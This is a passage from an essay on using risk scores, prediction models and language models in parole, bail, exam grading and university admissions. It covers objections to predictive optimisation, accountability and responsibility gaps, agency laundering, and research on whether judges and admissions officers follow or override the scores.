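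Human consideration also takes time, so institutions may ration it. Binns warns that this can create a new inequality. If software decides most cases and people read only the rest, some prisoners get individual justice and others don't. An institution would have to explain why the prisoners whose cases nobody read had a weaker claim to human consideration, which is easier if the software granted their requests.

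### Facts that nobody recorded

A formula can't weigh a fact that nobody entered. An institution can record more facts, but it can't list in advance everything that might matter. Bonicalzi, in *A matter of justice*, worries that a drive for uniformity would stop judges from bending a rule when circumstances require it.

This counts against the formula only if officials notice unrecorded facts and use them well. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, a 2003 study by the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, suggests that they may not. Dhami compared two models of how judges in two courts decided on bail. A simple shortcut predicted the judges' decisions better than a model that weighed the relevant facts together, as due process requires. The judges were "passing the buck" by following what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided. Those earlier decisions weren't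 significantly related to the facts of the case, so defendants didn't get much individual consideration even with a human judge.

Other judges may consider more facts. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, used 639 traffic cases to compare the same kind of shortcut with models that weigh facts together. They let each model use the number of facts that suited it best, and did not reproduce Dhami's result. The two studies show that having a person in charge doesn't guarantee that anyone weighs the facts, but they cover routine cases and can't settle how a parole board reads a file.

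Solove and Matsumi (2024) call the argument that machines should decide because humans decide badly the "Awful Human Argument". They are sceptical of it for decisions about people, partly because algorithms change the nature of the decision. Dhami's finding is as consistent with their doubts as with Schauer's. If a judge copies the prosecutor, a court could replace the judge with a score, but it could also give her more time or hide the prosecutor's recommendation until she has read the file.

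The argument therefore needs to be revised to accept that judgement uses generalisations and to require that officials actually look at the case. With those changes, it gives a good reason not to refuse someone parole on a prediction alone. It gives much less reason to object to placing a student in a course on that basis, and none to object to software that applies a rule about school places.

### Seven objections to deciding by prediction

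Wang and colleagues criticise a narrower practice, "predictive optimisation", which they define as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then basing a decision about them on the prediction. Essay-marking software falls outside this definition because it imitates past judgements.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary state, West Dakota, which abolishes its minimum driving age and gives licences to people who pass a driving test and have a low predicted risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first. Then families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their scores, and teenagers who fail can't find out why. Those who pass think they are safe and start taking more risks. Wang and colleagues argue that most real uses of the method are no better than this one, and that people accept them only because they are familiar. They make seven objections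 to the method.

**A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.** A student may seem likely to drop out because she is planning to move to another city, and an adviser can do little about that. Suppose a phone call would cut her chance of leaving from 90 to 88 per cent, and another student's from 50 to 30. An adviser who follows the risk scores would call the first student, although the call would reduce the second student's risk by ten times as much. Decisions can also change the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite research in which higher bail made people more likely to reoffend, so a court that raises bail because of a risk score may increase the risk. An institution can test which measures help which students or defendants, but the results may take years. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) also examines this gap between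 predicting and acting. Wang and all three colleagues are among its more than 30 contributors.

**The predicted outcome is a stand-in for the one that matters.** Arrests stand in for crimes. Universities that buy Navigate, which predicts who will drop out, choose different measures of success, such as still being enrolled the following autumn, graduating within four years or graduating at any time. A student who takes a year out to care for a parent and then finishes her degree counts as a failure by the first two measures and a success by the third.

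**The people scored differ from the people in the data.** The Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial checklist, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions. But in some places that use it, people commit new violent offences at less than a tenth of the rate in the original data. Thresholds based on the higher rate lead courts there to lock up too many people.

**Nobody can predict social outcomes very well.** People commit some crimes on impulse, which makes them hard to predict. Dressel and Farid found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. Wang and colleagues also cite a finding that many models are hardly more accurate than ones that use only a person's circumstances and ignore their choices. This weakens the claim that a score reflects how a person has behaved.

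**Errors fall unequally on different groups.** When base rates differ between groups, no adjustment can equalise every kind of error. Wang and colleagues add that adjusting the software does not address the causes of the difference. A court could, for example, help defendants get to their hearings instead of jailing those it expects to miss them.

Giving people a proper right to challenge their scores would use up the savings from automation, because they would need to see their data, understand the model and have someone review their complaint. COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, has produced wrong scores because of mistakes in criminal records, and defendants could not correct those mistakes.

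**People change their behaviour to suit the measure.** People answering the COMPAS questionnaire say whether they agree that somebody must sometimes be beaten up to send a message, and the best answer isn't hard to guess. Jorgensen replies that gaming matters only when people can improve the measure without improving what it stands for. Applicants who practise for the law-school entrance test also get better at the reasoning that law school needs, and a prisoner who learns welding only to improve his score still gains the skill.

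Some of these objections also apply to human judgement. An official who guesses who will reoffend also has to rely on arrests, can't foresee an impulsive crime and will make more errors about some groups than others. The evidence is also stronger against some systems than others. Wang and colleagues report concrete evidence against COMPAS on six of the seven points, but against Navigate on only two. The evidence on Navigate's other five is partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. A regulator might therefore demand more information about Navigate, but the missing evidence doesn't show that the software does harm.

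Wang and colleagues accept that the case against a system depends on what it does. A system needs a stronger justification if it imposes a burden, such as detention, than if it offers an opportunity. The same applies if the consequences are severe or the person can't go elsewhere. If a university has more good applicants than places, they suggest a partial lottery, which picks at random among everyone above a minimum standard instead of trying to predict who will do best. They don't recommend lotteries for bail, where equal treatment matters more.

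### Scores and the chance to reform

Wang and colleagues also say that prediction suits incapacitation (preventing crime by keeping people locked up) better than rehabilitation. Choosing the right people to keep locked up requires knowing who would reoffend. A forecast based on someone's past may give no information about what would change him, which staff need to know to rehabilitate him.

Researchers distinguish static risk factors, which stay fixed, from dynamic ones, which can change. Jorgensen lists age at first arrest, a previous conviction and sex as static factors, and includes having a job and current drug use among the dynamic ones. A score built only from static factors will be the same whether a prisoner spends ten years trying to reform or ten years fighting. If that score also decides parole, the prospect of parole gives him no reason to reform, though he may have other reasons,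 such as his family.

Many newer tools include changeable factors, which seems to answer the objection. Whether it does depends on the threshold. Take an invented score on which a prisoner needs fewer than 10 points to get a hearing:

| | Daniel | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Points for his past record | 12 | 7 |
| Points for addiction, bad conduct and having no job plan | 6 | 6 |
| Total on arrival | 18 | 13 |
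| Total if he fixes all three problems | 12 | 7 |

Paul can earn a hearing and Daniel can't, although both men's scores would fall if they changed. A prisoner has something to work for only if his fixed points total less than the threshold. A prison service that wants to know whether its score allows for reform should therefore count how many prisoners are in Daniel's position. In the formulas that Singh and Castillo built for Catalonia, progress never raised a prisoner's score. That is a sensible requirement, but Daniel's score meets it too, even though he can't earn a hearing.

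Some changeable factors, such as the number of years since the last offence, change without any effort from the prisoner, who can only wait. Others depend on other people. He can't finish a drug course that has no places, or line up a job if no employer will write to him.

Accuracy and encouragement may also conflict. Suppose men who finish a course reoffend only slightly less often than similar men who don't. An accurate score would fall by a point at most for finishing the course, which won't get many men below the threshold. A prison that wants men to sign up needs the course to count for more, but then the score is no longer the best available forecast. A single binding score can't do both jobs well, but a parole board can read the forecast and then decide separately how much credit to give for effort.

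The belief that people can change is important to people who work in probation. The editorial in the Probation Institute's practitioner journal, *Probation Quarterly* (2026), describes a profession that balances public protection with hope, which it calls vital for people on probation and essential for staff. Sabera argues that respecting someone as an individual includes recognising that he can reflect on a tendency to violence and control it. Sabera also warns that a high score may become self-fulfilling if a person comes to see himself as the label describes him. That is plausible, but Sabera gives no figures for how often it happens, and the bail research that Wang and colleagues cite is about money bail, which may affect people in other ways.

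A state can also remove the hope of parole without using a score. Louisiana has ended parole for almost everyone who commits a new crime, and a prisoner with no possibility of release has even less to work for than Daniel. If a state keeps parole partly to recognise people who have changed, using a score that can't reflect the change defeats that purpose. But this argument from reform doesn't establish that every prisoner is entitled to a chance of early release.

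### Grades and forecasts in education

Like a judgement of what someone deserves, a grade is about something the person has already done. A forecast of what a pupil would have written in an exam may be accurate and still not be a grade, as many English pupils felt when they got their results in 2020. This objection would remain even if the forecast were right for every pupil, since part of the point of an exam is that a pupil can do better than anyone expected. The objection doesn't apply to software that marks a finished exam script.

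Universities have better reason to use forecasts when they choose applicants, because they want students who will cope with the course. But Wang and colleagues point out that admissions officers often have many aims. A model that ranks applicants by their predicted first-year marks serves only one of them. It may also favour applicants whose parents can help with the rent, since students who don't need a part-time job have more time to study.

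Forecasts in education can also cause the outcomes they predict. Suppose a college sends students who seem likely to fail into a slower programme that costs more and takes an extra year. Some of them run out of money and leave. The next version of the model is trained on data in which students like these rarely graduate, and the college has no record of how they would have done on the ordinary course.

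The reverse can happen if the college offers help. Students with poor marks get a tutor and stay, so a model trained on their records may rate poor marks as harmless. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital tool with this flaw, which rated patients with asthma as less likely to need readmission because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A college that trusted such a model might stop tutoring the students who benefit from it.

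### Language models that read the whole file

Weizenbaum and the critics of COMPAS were mostly thinking of programs with a fixed list of inputs. A language model can read a warden's letter, a medical report and a transcript of the hearing. If the medical report says that a prisoner is nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, the model can take that into account even though nobody thought to include eyesight in a formula. This greatly weakens the claim that a system can't weigh unforeseen facts. Like a commissioner who only reads the file, the model still can't weigh facts that never reach it.

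Instead of asking only for a forecast, an institution could also give the model the parole law and ask whether the board should release the man, considering punishment and reform as well as risk. That answer would avoid the objection that a prediction serves only one purpose, along with some of the objections to predictive optimisation. However, Wang and colleagues note that a model that learns from past human decisions reproduces all their faults except inconsistency.

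Berry denies that a system like ChatGPT exercises judgement. He describes its output as a computed decision, produced by logical functions running through code. This describes the mechanism accurately, but it doesn't settle whether such a mechanism can weigh reasons. Better computers could overturn Weizenbaum's claim that "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", but no improvement in performance could refute his claim, in the same passage, that computers would "always and necessarily" decide on unacceptable grounds.

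For a prisoner, it matters whether the model responds to the right things, and a parole board could test this. It could give the model the same file twice with one relevant sentence changed, and see whether the answer changes by a reasonable amount. It could then change only the prisoner's name and see whether the answer stays the same. The model's written reasons would be weaker evidence, because a well-written paragraph about a man's remorse could easily produce what Berry, in an earlier article, *The Limits of Computation*, calls the "ELIZA effect", people's tendency to see understanding in a computer's words.

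The marking experiments suggest two more faults to check for in a parole system. The models in those tests marked the best and worst essays too close to the middle, and they followed a wrong answer key even when it contradicted physics. Newer models may do neither. But a parole system with these faults would be least reliable for unusual prisoners, who have the most to gain from judgement, and it would repeat any mistake in the file. One article in Probation Quarterly explores how parole dossiers can shape a prisoner's identity and diminish his agency. A model that uses only the dossier relies on officials' description of him, unless he gets a chance to reply.

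A model that weighs every fact also loses some of the advantages that made people want formulas. Nobody can publish in advance how much a warden's letter will count, and a second model might give the same letter a different weight. The state could write the weights into the instructions, but then officials would have to foresee the relevant facts, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

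Even a model that assessed files better than any commissioner would not have the authority to choose between the purposes of parole. The law often leaves open how much further punishment a crime deserves once a prisoner has become safe, and reasonable people disagree. The public has given commissioners the job of deciding and can remove them from it, though being human doesn't make their answers correct. Weizenbaum thought that computers put this accountability at risk. He complained in 1972 that no human was any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which left people with no basis for challenging it.

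## Who answers for the decision?

The computer industry shared some of Weizenbaum's worry. In a 1979 slide, IBM warned that nobody can ever hold a computer accountable (Blog of the APA, American Philosophical Association, 2023). That is true, but nobody can hold a marking scheme or a sentencing guideline accountable either, and institutions rely on both. What matters is whether some person or body has to answer for what the rule or program does.

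### Actors and forums

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, parliament, auditor, professional body or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, which can be as informal as bad publicity. If no consequence is possible, the actor is only giving out information. Publishing a formula doesn't make anybody accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine it and nobody has to reply.

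A binding parole score like Louisiana's involves at least four actors:

| Actor | Answers to | Can explain | Where the link can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Voters and courts | Why people above a threshold get no hearing | It never considers a particular prisoner, and most American states do not let prisoners vote |
| Prison service | Legislature, auditors and courts | Where the data came from and how well the tool predicts | It can reply that the law gives it no choice |
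| Developer | Prison service, under a contract | How the formula works | It may have no duty to the prisoner and may keep the formula secret |
| Parole board | Governor and courts | Why it refused the people it heard | It has made no decision about a man it never sees |

The prisoner ought to be part of the forum, since he has the most to lose. He can write to all four, but none of them has to give him an answer that could change the result. Legislators can defend the rule and prison staff can defend the number, but nobody has to explain why this man, with his conduct since he went to prison, should not get a hearing.

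A law that denied parole to all murderers would have the same effect as a binding score on a murderer who had reformed. But legislators who pass such a law know whom it excludes. When they make a score binding, they vote for a threshold on a formula that other people wrote. If the developers later changed a weight, some prisoners could lose their hearings without legislators voting on the change.

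Pupils in England had little more formal recourse in 2020 than prisoners do, because they could not appeal against the method that calculated their grades. But they could protest in public and their parents could vote, and the government soon gave way. Prisoners have far less power to impose consequences on anyone.

### Many hands

Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands". So many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders can't tell whom to question, and the result may come from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this idea to computers in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updates her argument. Machine learning involves even more people. Some choose what to predict, others collect the data or train and compare models, and others monitor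 the system in use. Many of them start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. If an exam board's software marks down pupils who write in a regional dialect, the fault may lie in the original company's training text, the sample essays that the board supplied or the instructions that a contractor wrote.

Nissenbaum identified other barriers to accountability. Software companies use licence terms to disclaim liability, and programmers treat bugs as a fact of nature for which nobody is to blame. This second excuse is more plausible for a statistical tool, because some errors are certain. A developer could tell a harmless man whom the tool has flagged that he is one of the expected errors.

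People blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. In August 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. But the algorithm had kept results fairly close to those of earlier years, as his education secretary had asked.

Bovens describes four ways to assign responsibility when many people contribute to a decision. The whole organisation can answer for it, or the person at the top, or every member equally, or each member according to what they did. Judging each person's contribution is the fairest, but a prisoner can hardly trace a fault through a chain of suppliers. Holding every member answerable is unfair to a clerk who only typed in the data. Whether the person at the top is held answerable depends on politics. Within weeks of the grading crisis, the head of Ofqual had resigned and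 the education department's most senior civil servant had lost his job, but Williamson, the minister who set the target, stayed for another year.

It is usually most practical to hold the organisation that uses an automated system answerable for its decisions. A prison service, for example, would answer to the prisoner for a wrong score, whoever caused it, and could then pursue its supplier. Cooper and colleagues think that tracing harm back through borrowed models is a solvable technical problem, so a supplier should not be able to avoid responsibility just by pointing out how many people were involved.

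### Machines that nobody controls

When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to find the person responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that with some machines there is no such person. It is fair to blame people only for what they could control. Normally, the maker controls what a machine can do, and the operator takes over responsibility by using it as the manual prescribes. But some machines keep learning while in use, and then neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office block leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have foreseen this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

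This argument doesn't apply well to Louisiana's risk score, because people chose its inputs and the state can test it on old records before relying on it. Matthias himself accepts that people can inspect and correct systems built from explicit rules. The argument applies better to a language model, because nobody can tell from its internal numbers what it will output for an unusual parole file. But an agency can keep to one version of the model and test it on thousands of files before using it.

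Using a system that nobody can predict is also a choice, and someone can answer for it. Matthias partly concedes this when he says that a company might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He treats that as a separate point, but it is the main one for public decisions. Accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't require guilt, so the prison service can still have a duty to explain why it used the system and to correct a particular error, even if nobody deserves blame for it.

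### Blame for the nearest person

The public sometimes blames the human operator for a failure that had several causes. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied how people assigned blame after accidents with automated systems, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had already ignored repeated trouble with blocked filters, and a maintenance worker had left another valve in the wrong position two days earlier. But the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish compares the operator, who takes the blame and so protects the system,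 to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's evidence comes from case studies and press coverage of accidents, and none of it concerns schools or prisons. An advisory score could still put a parole commissioner in a similar position. If she releases a man the tool rated high-risk and he kills someone, she will have to explain why she ignored the warning. If she follows the score and keeps a harmless man in prison, nobody will find out that he was harmless. She did not design the tool and can't check it, but she bears the risk of disagreeing with it. A binding score would protect her from that risk by taking the decision away from her, which may be part of its appeal to officials.

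### Using a tool to disown a choice

In the cases Elish studied, blame fell on someone with little control. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, use the term "agency laundering" for cases where people hide their control over a decision. In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She appoints a committee she knows will abolish it, then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided.

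Their definition has five parts. Somebody is responsible for a matter, gives a tool or another body a role in it, and presents that tool or body as neutral or reliable. This hides how much of the result is her own doing, so she fails to account for it. The last part matters most. A department head who appoints the same committee because she believes departments should be run democratically isn't laundering anything, even if she can guess the outcome, because she can honestly explain what she did.

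Rubel and colleagues think that Houston's school district laundered its responsibility for dismissing teachers. The district defended its value-added scores as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But pupils can make slow progress for reasons that have nothing to do with the teacher. The American Statistical Association pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores that such models use. A teacher dismissed as "ineffective" had therefore probably received a false explanation. The charge of laundering is only partly convincing, since the school board had openly set a goal for removing low-scoring teachers, but the district did fail to justify blaming teachers for their pupils' results.

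Rubel and colleagues contrast Houston with the case of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin, whose judge mentioned his COMPAS scores when sending him to prison for six years. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had given other, independent reasons. Rubel and colleagues conclude that this was not laundering, because the ruling leaves responsibility with the judge, but they admit that the judge might have found those reasons after seeing the score. A judge can easily meet the court's requirement on paper, because most criminal files contain something that would support a severe sentence.

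This diagnosis also casts doubt on Matthias's. If an agency installs an unpredictable system and then says nobody could have foreseen the system's errors, it may be laundering its own choice. A university can use human checkers the same way, by letting software mark students' essays and then saying its lecturers approved every mark.

Each of these problems has a different remedy. If many hands share a decision, the state can name in advance one body that must answer for it. If people really do lack control over the system, the state can compensate those harmed by errors or refuse to use it. If officials take the blame for things they can't control, the state can give them more control or shift the blame to the people who have that control. The remedy for laundering is to make the people who chose the system give their own reasons. Louisiana's legislators voted openly, so they have not hidden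 their part. But if somebody asks them why Alexander should not have a hearing, they can't just answer that TIGER rated him a moderate risk. They would have to say why old parole violations should count for more than what he has done since.

### Why people need reasons

A prisoner needs reasons in order to contest a decision. If he is told only that his risk is "moderate", he can't know whether a clerk entered another man's conviction, whether someone miscalculated the score, or whether the score is correct and the rule is unfair. A list of the facts that raised his score would let him check the record and the arithmetic. To challenge the rule, he also needs a justification, which a calculation can't provide. A developer may be able to show that old parole violations predict new crimes, but legislators should have to justify denying a 70-year-old man a hearing because of them.

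Officials also need to know the reasons behind a score to judge how much weight to give it. Suppose that men over 65 reoffend half as often as younger men with similar records, and that a tool gives a man of 70 a 30 per cent risk. If the tool ignores age, the parole board should put his risk at about 15 per cent. If the tool already allows for age, the board should keep the figure at 30 per cent, because halving it would count his age twice. The board can't tell which figure to use unless it knows what went into the score. The same problem arises when a prisoner has completed a drug course or received a good report from the warden.

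Explaining a decision helps only if somebody can act on the explanation. Even a full explanation of Alexander's rating would not have got him a hearing, because the score was binding.

### Secret formulas and opaque models

Companies sometimes withhold the reasons for a score. Loomis could see his scores and his own answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, but not how the program weighed them, because its owner treats that as a trade secret. Katyal (2019) objects in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that courts too often defer to such systems, and deny defendants the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. She expects little help from legislators and looks instead to measures within companies: codes of conduct, published assessments of a system's effects on people, and protection for employees who reveal wrongdoing.

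These measures might expose a bad product eventually, but a man awaiting sentence can't count on an employee coming forward in time. A public body can do more for him by refusing to buy a tool unless the contract lets independent experts examine it. It need not give up much accuracy by doing so. Dressel and Farid's two-fact formula did about as well as COMPAS, and anyone can check it by hand.

Disclosure may not be enough for more complex models. A lawyer could check a table of points in an afternoon, but she could learn almost nothing from reading the billions of numbers inside a language model. She would have to test the model on altered versions of her client's file. The tests might show that removing one old conviction changes the answer, but not why the model gives that conviction so much weight. An agency that chooses such a model over a simple table should therefore be able to show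 that the model does enough good to make up for the lack of reasons for its answers.

### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that opacity is also a political problem. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. He builds on an argument for rule by experts that the philosopher David Estlund examined. According to this argument, if good results make a decision legitimate, and some people know better than others how to get them, those people should have the power to decide. Anyone who accepts this should also hand decisions to algorithms that get better results than people do.

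Danaher argues that public decisions need legitimate procedures as well as good results. A court that extracted accurate evidence by treating witnesses cruelly would still lack a legitimate procedure. He thinks people should also be able to understand public decisions and take part in making them. Keeping an official in charge doesn't ensure this, since she may be unable to second-guess a system that relies on factors too complex for anyone to follow. Danaher is pessimistic about a solution. He thinks it would be wrong to give up the benefits of such systems, but doubts that people can keep them without losing some control and understanding.

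*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that Danaher oversimplifies, and that opacity undermines a government's legitimacy only when it leads to further wrongs, such as breaches of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. It also questions whether the usual standards for human governments suit algorithms.

The reply works well for school places. Parents can debate whether siblings or neighbours should come first without understanding the software, and they have grounds to complain if it departs from the published priorities. With parole, the policy is harder to separate from the model. If voters know that the score counts an old marijuana conviction, they can debate whether it should keep a man in prison. If a model has found its own patterns in thousands of files, they may have no such item to debate. They could still argue about how many people the state releases and how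 many reoffend, but not about what should count against a person.

Citizens can't follow everything governments do, so they often rely on others to do it for them. Most people in Louisiana have never studied TIGER, but they can read about its inputs because ProPublica's reporters investigated it. That kind of scrutiny requires a system that at least some outsiders can understand, and it takes time. In 2020 Ofqual published its full method too late for outside statisticians to prevent any mistakes.

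### Academic judgement and AI marking

Universities in England and Wales are unusually protected from having to answer for the marks they give. Students can take complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering any part of a complaint that concerns "matters of academic judgment". The OIA applies this phrase to questions on which "the opinion of an academic expert is essential". A student can complain that the university lost a page of her essay or broke its own marking rules, but not that the essay deserved 65 instead of 58.

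Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that this protection depends on an expert having read the work and formed a view. The OIA can investigate who or what decided a mark, because that is a question of fact. In a case summary from July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA reasonably gave more weight to the marker's account of the marking than to AI-detection software. That defence will be harder to use once software is officially part of the marking.

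Suppose that software suggests 58 for an essay and a lecturer approves it. If she had already read the essay and reached 58 herself, the university can still claim academic judgement. If she approved 60 such marks in an hour, she can't have read the essays properly, and the student has a good argument that no expert ever formed a view. In a less clear case, she might skim the essay after seeing the suggested mark. According to Wonkhe, Ofqual warned in January 2026 that people who review AI marks may "omit the thinking required by the original task". Ofqual noted that having a person and the software mark separately keeps the software's mark from influencing the person's, and that a proper review of every answer would bring "no efficiency gain".

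Matthias had noticed the same difficulty in software that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no specialist. A specialist could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but where a specialist is available, the software is not needed. A university likewise saves money only to the extent that its lecturers do less of the judging, which weakens its claim to the exemption.

Losing the exemption might make universities more accountable. At present a student has to accept an expert's view of her essay even if another expert would have disagreed, and the Durham markers hardly agreed at all on which scripts were better. Students would benefit if AI marking let them challenge their marks, but they would lose something if no teacher read their work.

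### Can software be more accountable than people?

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein make the opposing case in their 2018 article *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They argue that human decisions are so hard to examine that courts often can't tell whether anybody has discriminated, and that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A judge may sincerely deny being biased and still be biased, and she can't decide the same case again as if for the first time with only the defendant's race changed. An auditor can run that test on software, using thousands of files.

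The study of judges in Cook County could not identify which judges were fair. If a court used software instead, an auditor would know exactly what to examine. People who write software also have to specify what it should predict and which facts it may use, so others can question those choices. And a correction to the software applies at once everywhere it is used, whereas retraining or removing a biased judge affects only that judge's decisions.

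Kleinberg and his co-authors stress that none of this happens automatically. Auditors need the data behind the model, a record of what its designers built it to predict, and the model itself or a way to run it on files they choose. They also need to know which version produced each score and what the official then did. Houston's school district couldn't have supplied all of this, because it didn't have the formulas or software for its own teachers' scores.

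Even with full access to a tool, an auditor may not be able to tell whether it is racially biased. If the tool doesn't use race, changing a prisoner's race in the file won't change his score, even though his address or arrest record may partly stand in for race. The auditor must instead compare the tool's errors across racial groups. That requires records of race, which some institutions don't keep. It also requires records of what people did after release, which don't exist for people who stayed in prison.

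An audit also supplies only part of what Bovens requires. ProPublica's findings about COMPAS and race started a public dispute, but their publication did not oblige any court to answer them. Cooper and colleagues dislike the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it treats accountability as a property of the software, when developers, owners and operators owe it to other people.

A prison service that discovers a fault in its risk score can correct every future score in a day. It also has to find the people who have already missed a hearing because of the fault, which it can do only if it kept their old scores and the data used to calculate them.

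## If the system only advises, do people still decide?

Courts, probation services and universities that use scores often tell critics that the score only advises and a person still decides. This protects people from a bad score only if the decision-maker tends to override wrong scores and follow correct ones. Researchers have tested whether judges, teachers, admissions officers and members of the public do this.

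### When an override helps

Suppose a tool gives the wrong answer in 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and staff may override it. They override 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones, so they have some ability to tell the two apart. They correct 60 errors but add 80, because the tool gave 800 right answers. The institution ends up with 220 errors, 20 more than if staff had always followed the tool.

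Whether overrides help depends on how accurate the tool is as well as on how skilled the staff are. If e is the tool's error rate, h the share of wrong answers that staff override and f the share of right answers that they override, then overrides reduce errors only if

h / f > (1 − e) / e

With an error rate of 20 per cent, staff must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. In the example they were three times as likely. The table shows what the same staff would do to a worse tool and a better one:

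| Tool's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Errors added | Final errors | Ratio h / f must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 120 | 60 | 340 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 60 | 80 | 220 | 4 |
| 100 | 30 | 90 | 160 | 9 |

These staff improve the worst tool's results but make the best tool's results worse. So an agency that buys a more accurate tool needs its staff to get better at noticing errors, just as the errors become rarer.

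How often staff disagree with a tool is a poor guide to how well they check it. The staff in the first example overrode 140 answers. If they had picked 140 at random, they would have disagreed just as often but ended up with 284 errors. Yet *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the software too often. An office could satisfy that guidance by disagreeing more, whether or not its disagreements were right.

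The arithmetic assumes that every case has a right answer and that all errors are equally bad. That is nearly true of placing students in courses but less true of sentencing, where a judge may accept a forecast and still have a good reason not to act on it.

### Judges who received scores

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail, and made release without money bail the default for people rated low or moderate risk. The economist Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of people released before trial rose only a little, and that increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. More people missed court dates or committed new crimes while awaiting trial.

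Alex Albright, who studied the same reform, found that judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for black defendants than for comparable white defendants with the same score. The judges' freedom to override the default increased the racial gap in detention.

Virginia gave judges risk scores when they sentenced people for certain felonies. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that people with high scores got longer sentences than before and people with low scores got shorter ones. But the expected gains in public safety did not appear, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who often have high scores because young people reoffend more. Judges also used the scores less over time.

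A researcher who counts only reoffending will record that leniency toward young offenders as a mistake. Many judges would say that a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a man of 40 for the same crime. If they are right, the judges in Virginia were using their discretion properly, to account for something the score left out. But a government that bought the tool to reduce crime would get a smaller reduction than it paid for, because its judges were unwilling to act on youth, one of the best predictors of crime.

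An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared similar cases with and without a score more cleanly than either study could. Researchers used court case numbers to decide at random whether a judge setting bail would receive the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor checklist. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases and found that providing the checklist had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Using the same trial, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the checklist's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The judge could already see most of what goes into the checklist, such as the charge and the criminal record, so the judge may have learned little from it.

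Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that these tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges override them often, and few studies have established when the overrides help. So there is little evidence from American courts that judges will obey a score or that a score will make them more accurate.

### Admissions officers and two equally good models

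A score might still determine the outcome in some close cases. Researchers could test this by showing officials good scores for some people and bad scores for others just like them, but that would be unethical because it would deliberately harm the second group. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem in a study at a highly selective American university.

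Researchers built two models that predicted whether a university would admit an applicant. Both used the same method and the same kinds of information, including grades, essays and activities, but one learned from a single year of past applications and the other from two. The models were about equally accurate. Each gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10, and for 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants the two scores differed, by about two points on average. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which score to show the admissions officers, who did not know which model it came from. When the scores differed, chance therefore determined whether the officers saw the higher or the lower one.

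When the people deciding saw the higher of an applicant's two scores, the applicant's chance of admission rose by 0.42 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance. Even when the two scores were far apart, the higher one did not consistently help. In Catalonia, nearly a third of released prisoners could have got a different rating from an equally good formula. In admissions, the same kind of arbitrary choice seems to have had little effect, because people decided whom to admit.

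The result is only partly reassuring. The experiment can rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so an effect of one percentage point would raise their chances by a quarter. All the applicants had a score of some kind, so the study can't show what would happen without scores. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but didn't care about a difference of a point or two in score.

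The university's setup made deference to the score unlikely. It described the score as a rough signal to help officers decide where to focus. There was no threshold, so no applicant advanced or was eliminated because of a score. The officers were experienced, and they had recommendation letters that the models did not use. A parole commissioner with a thin file, a "high risk" label and a few minutes per case is in a very different position.

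### Teachers who saw a wrong mark

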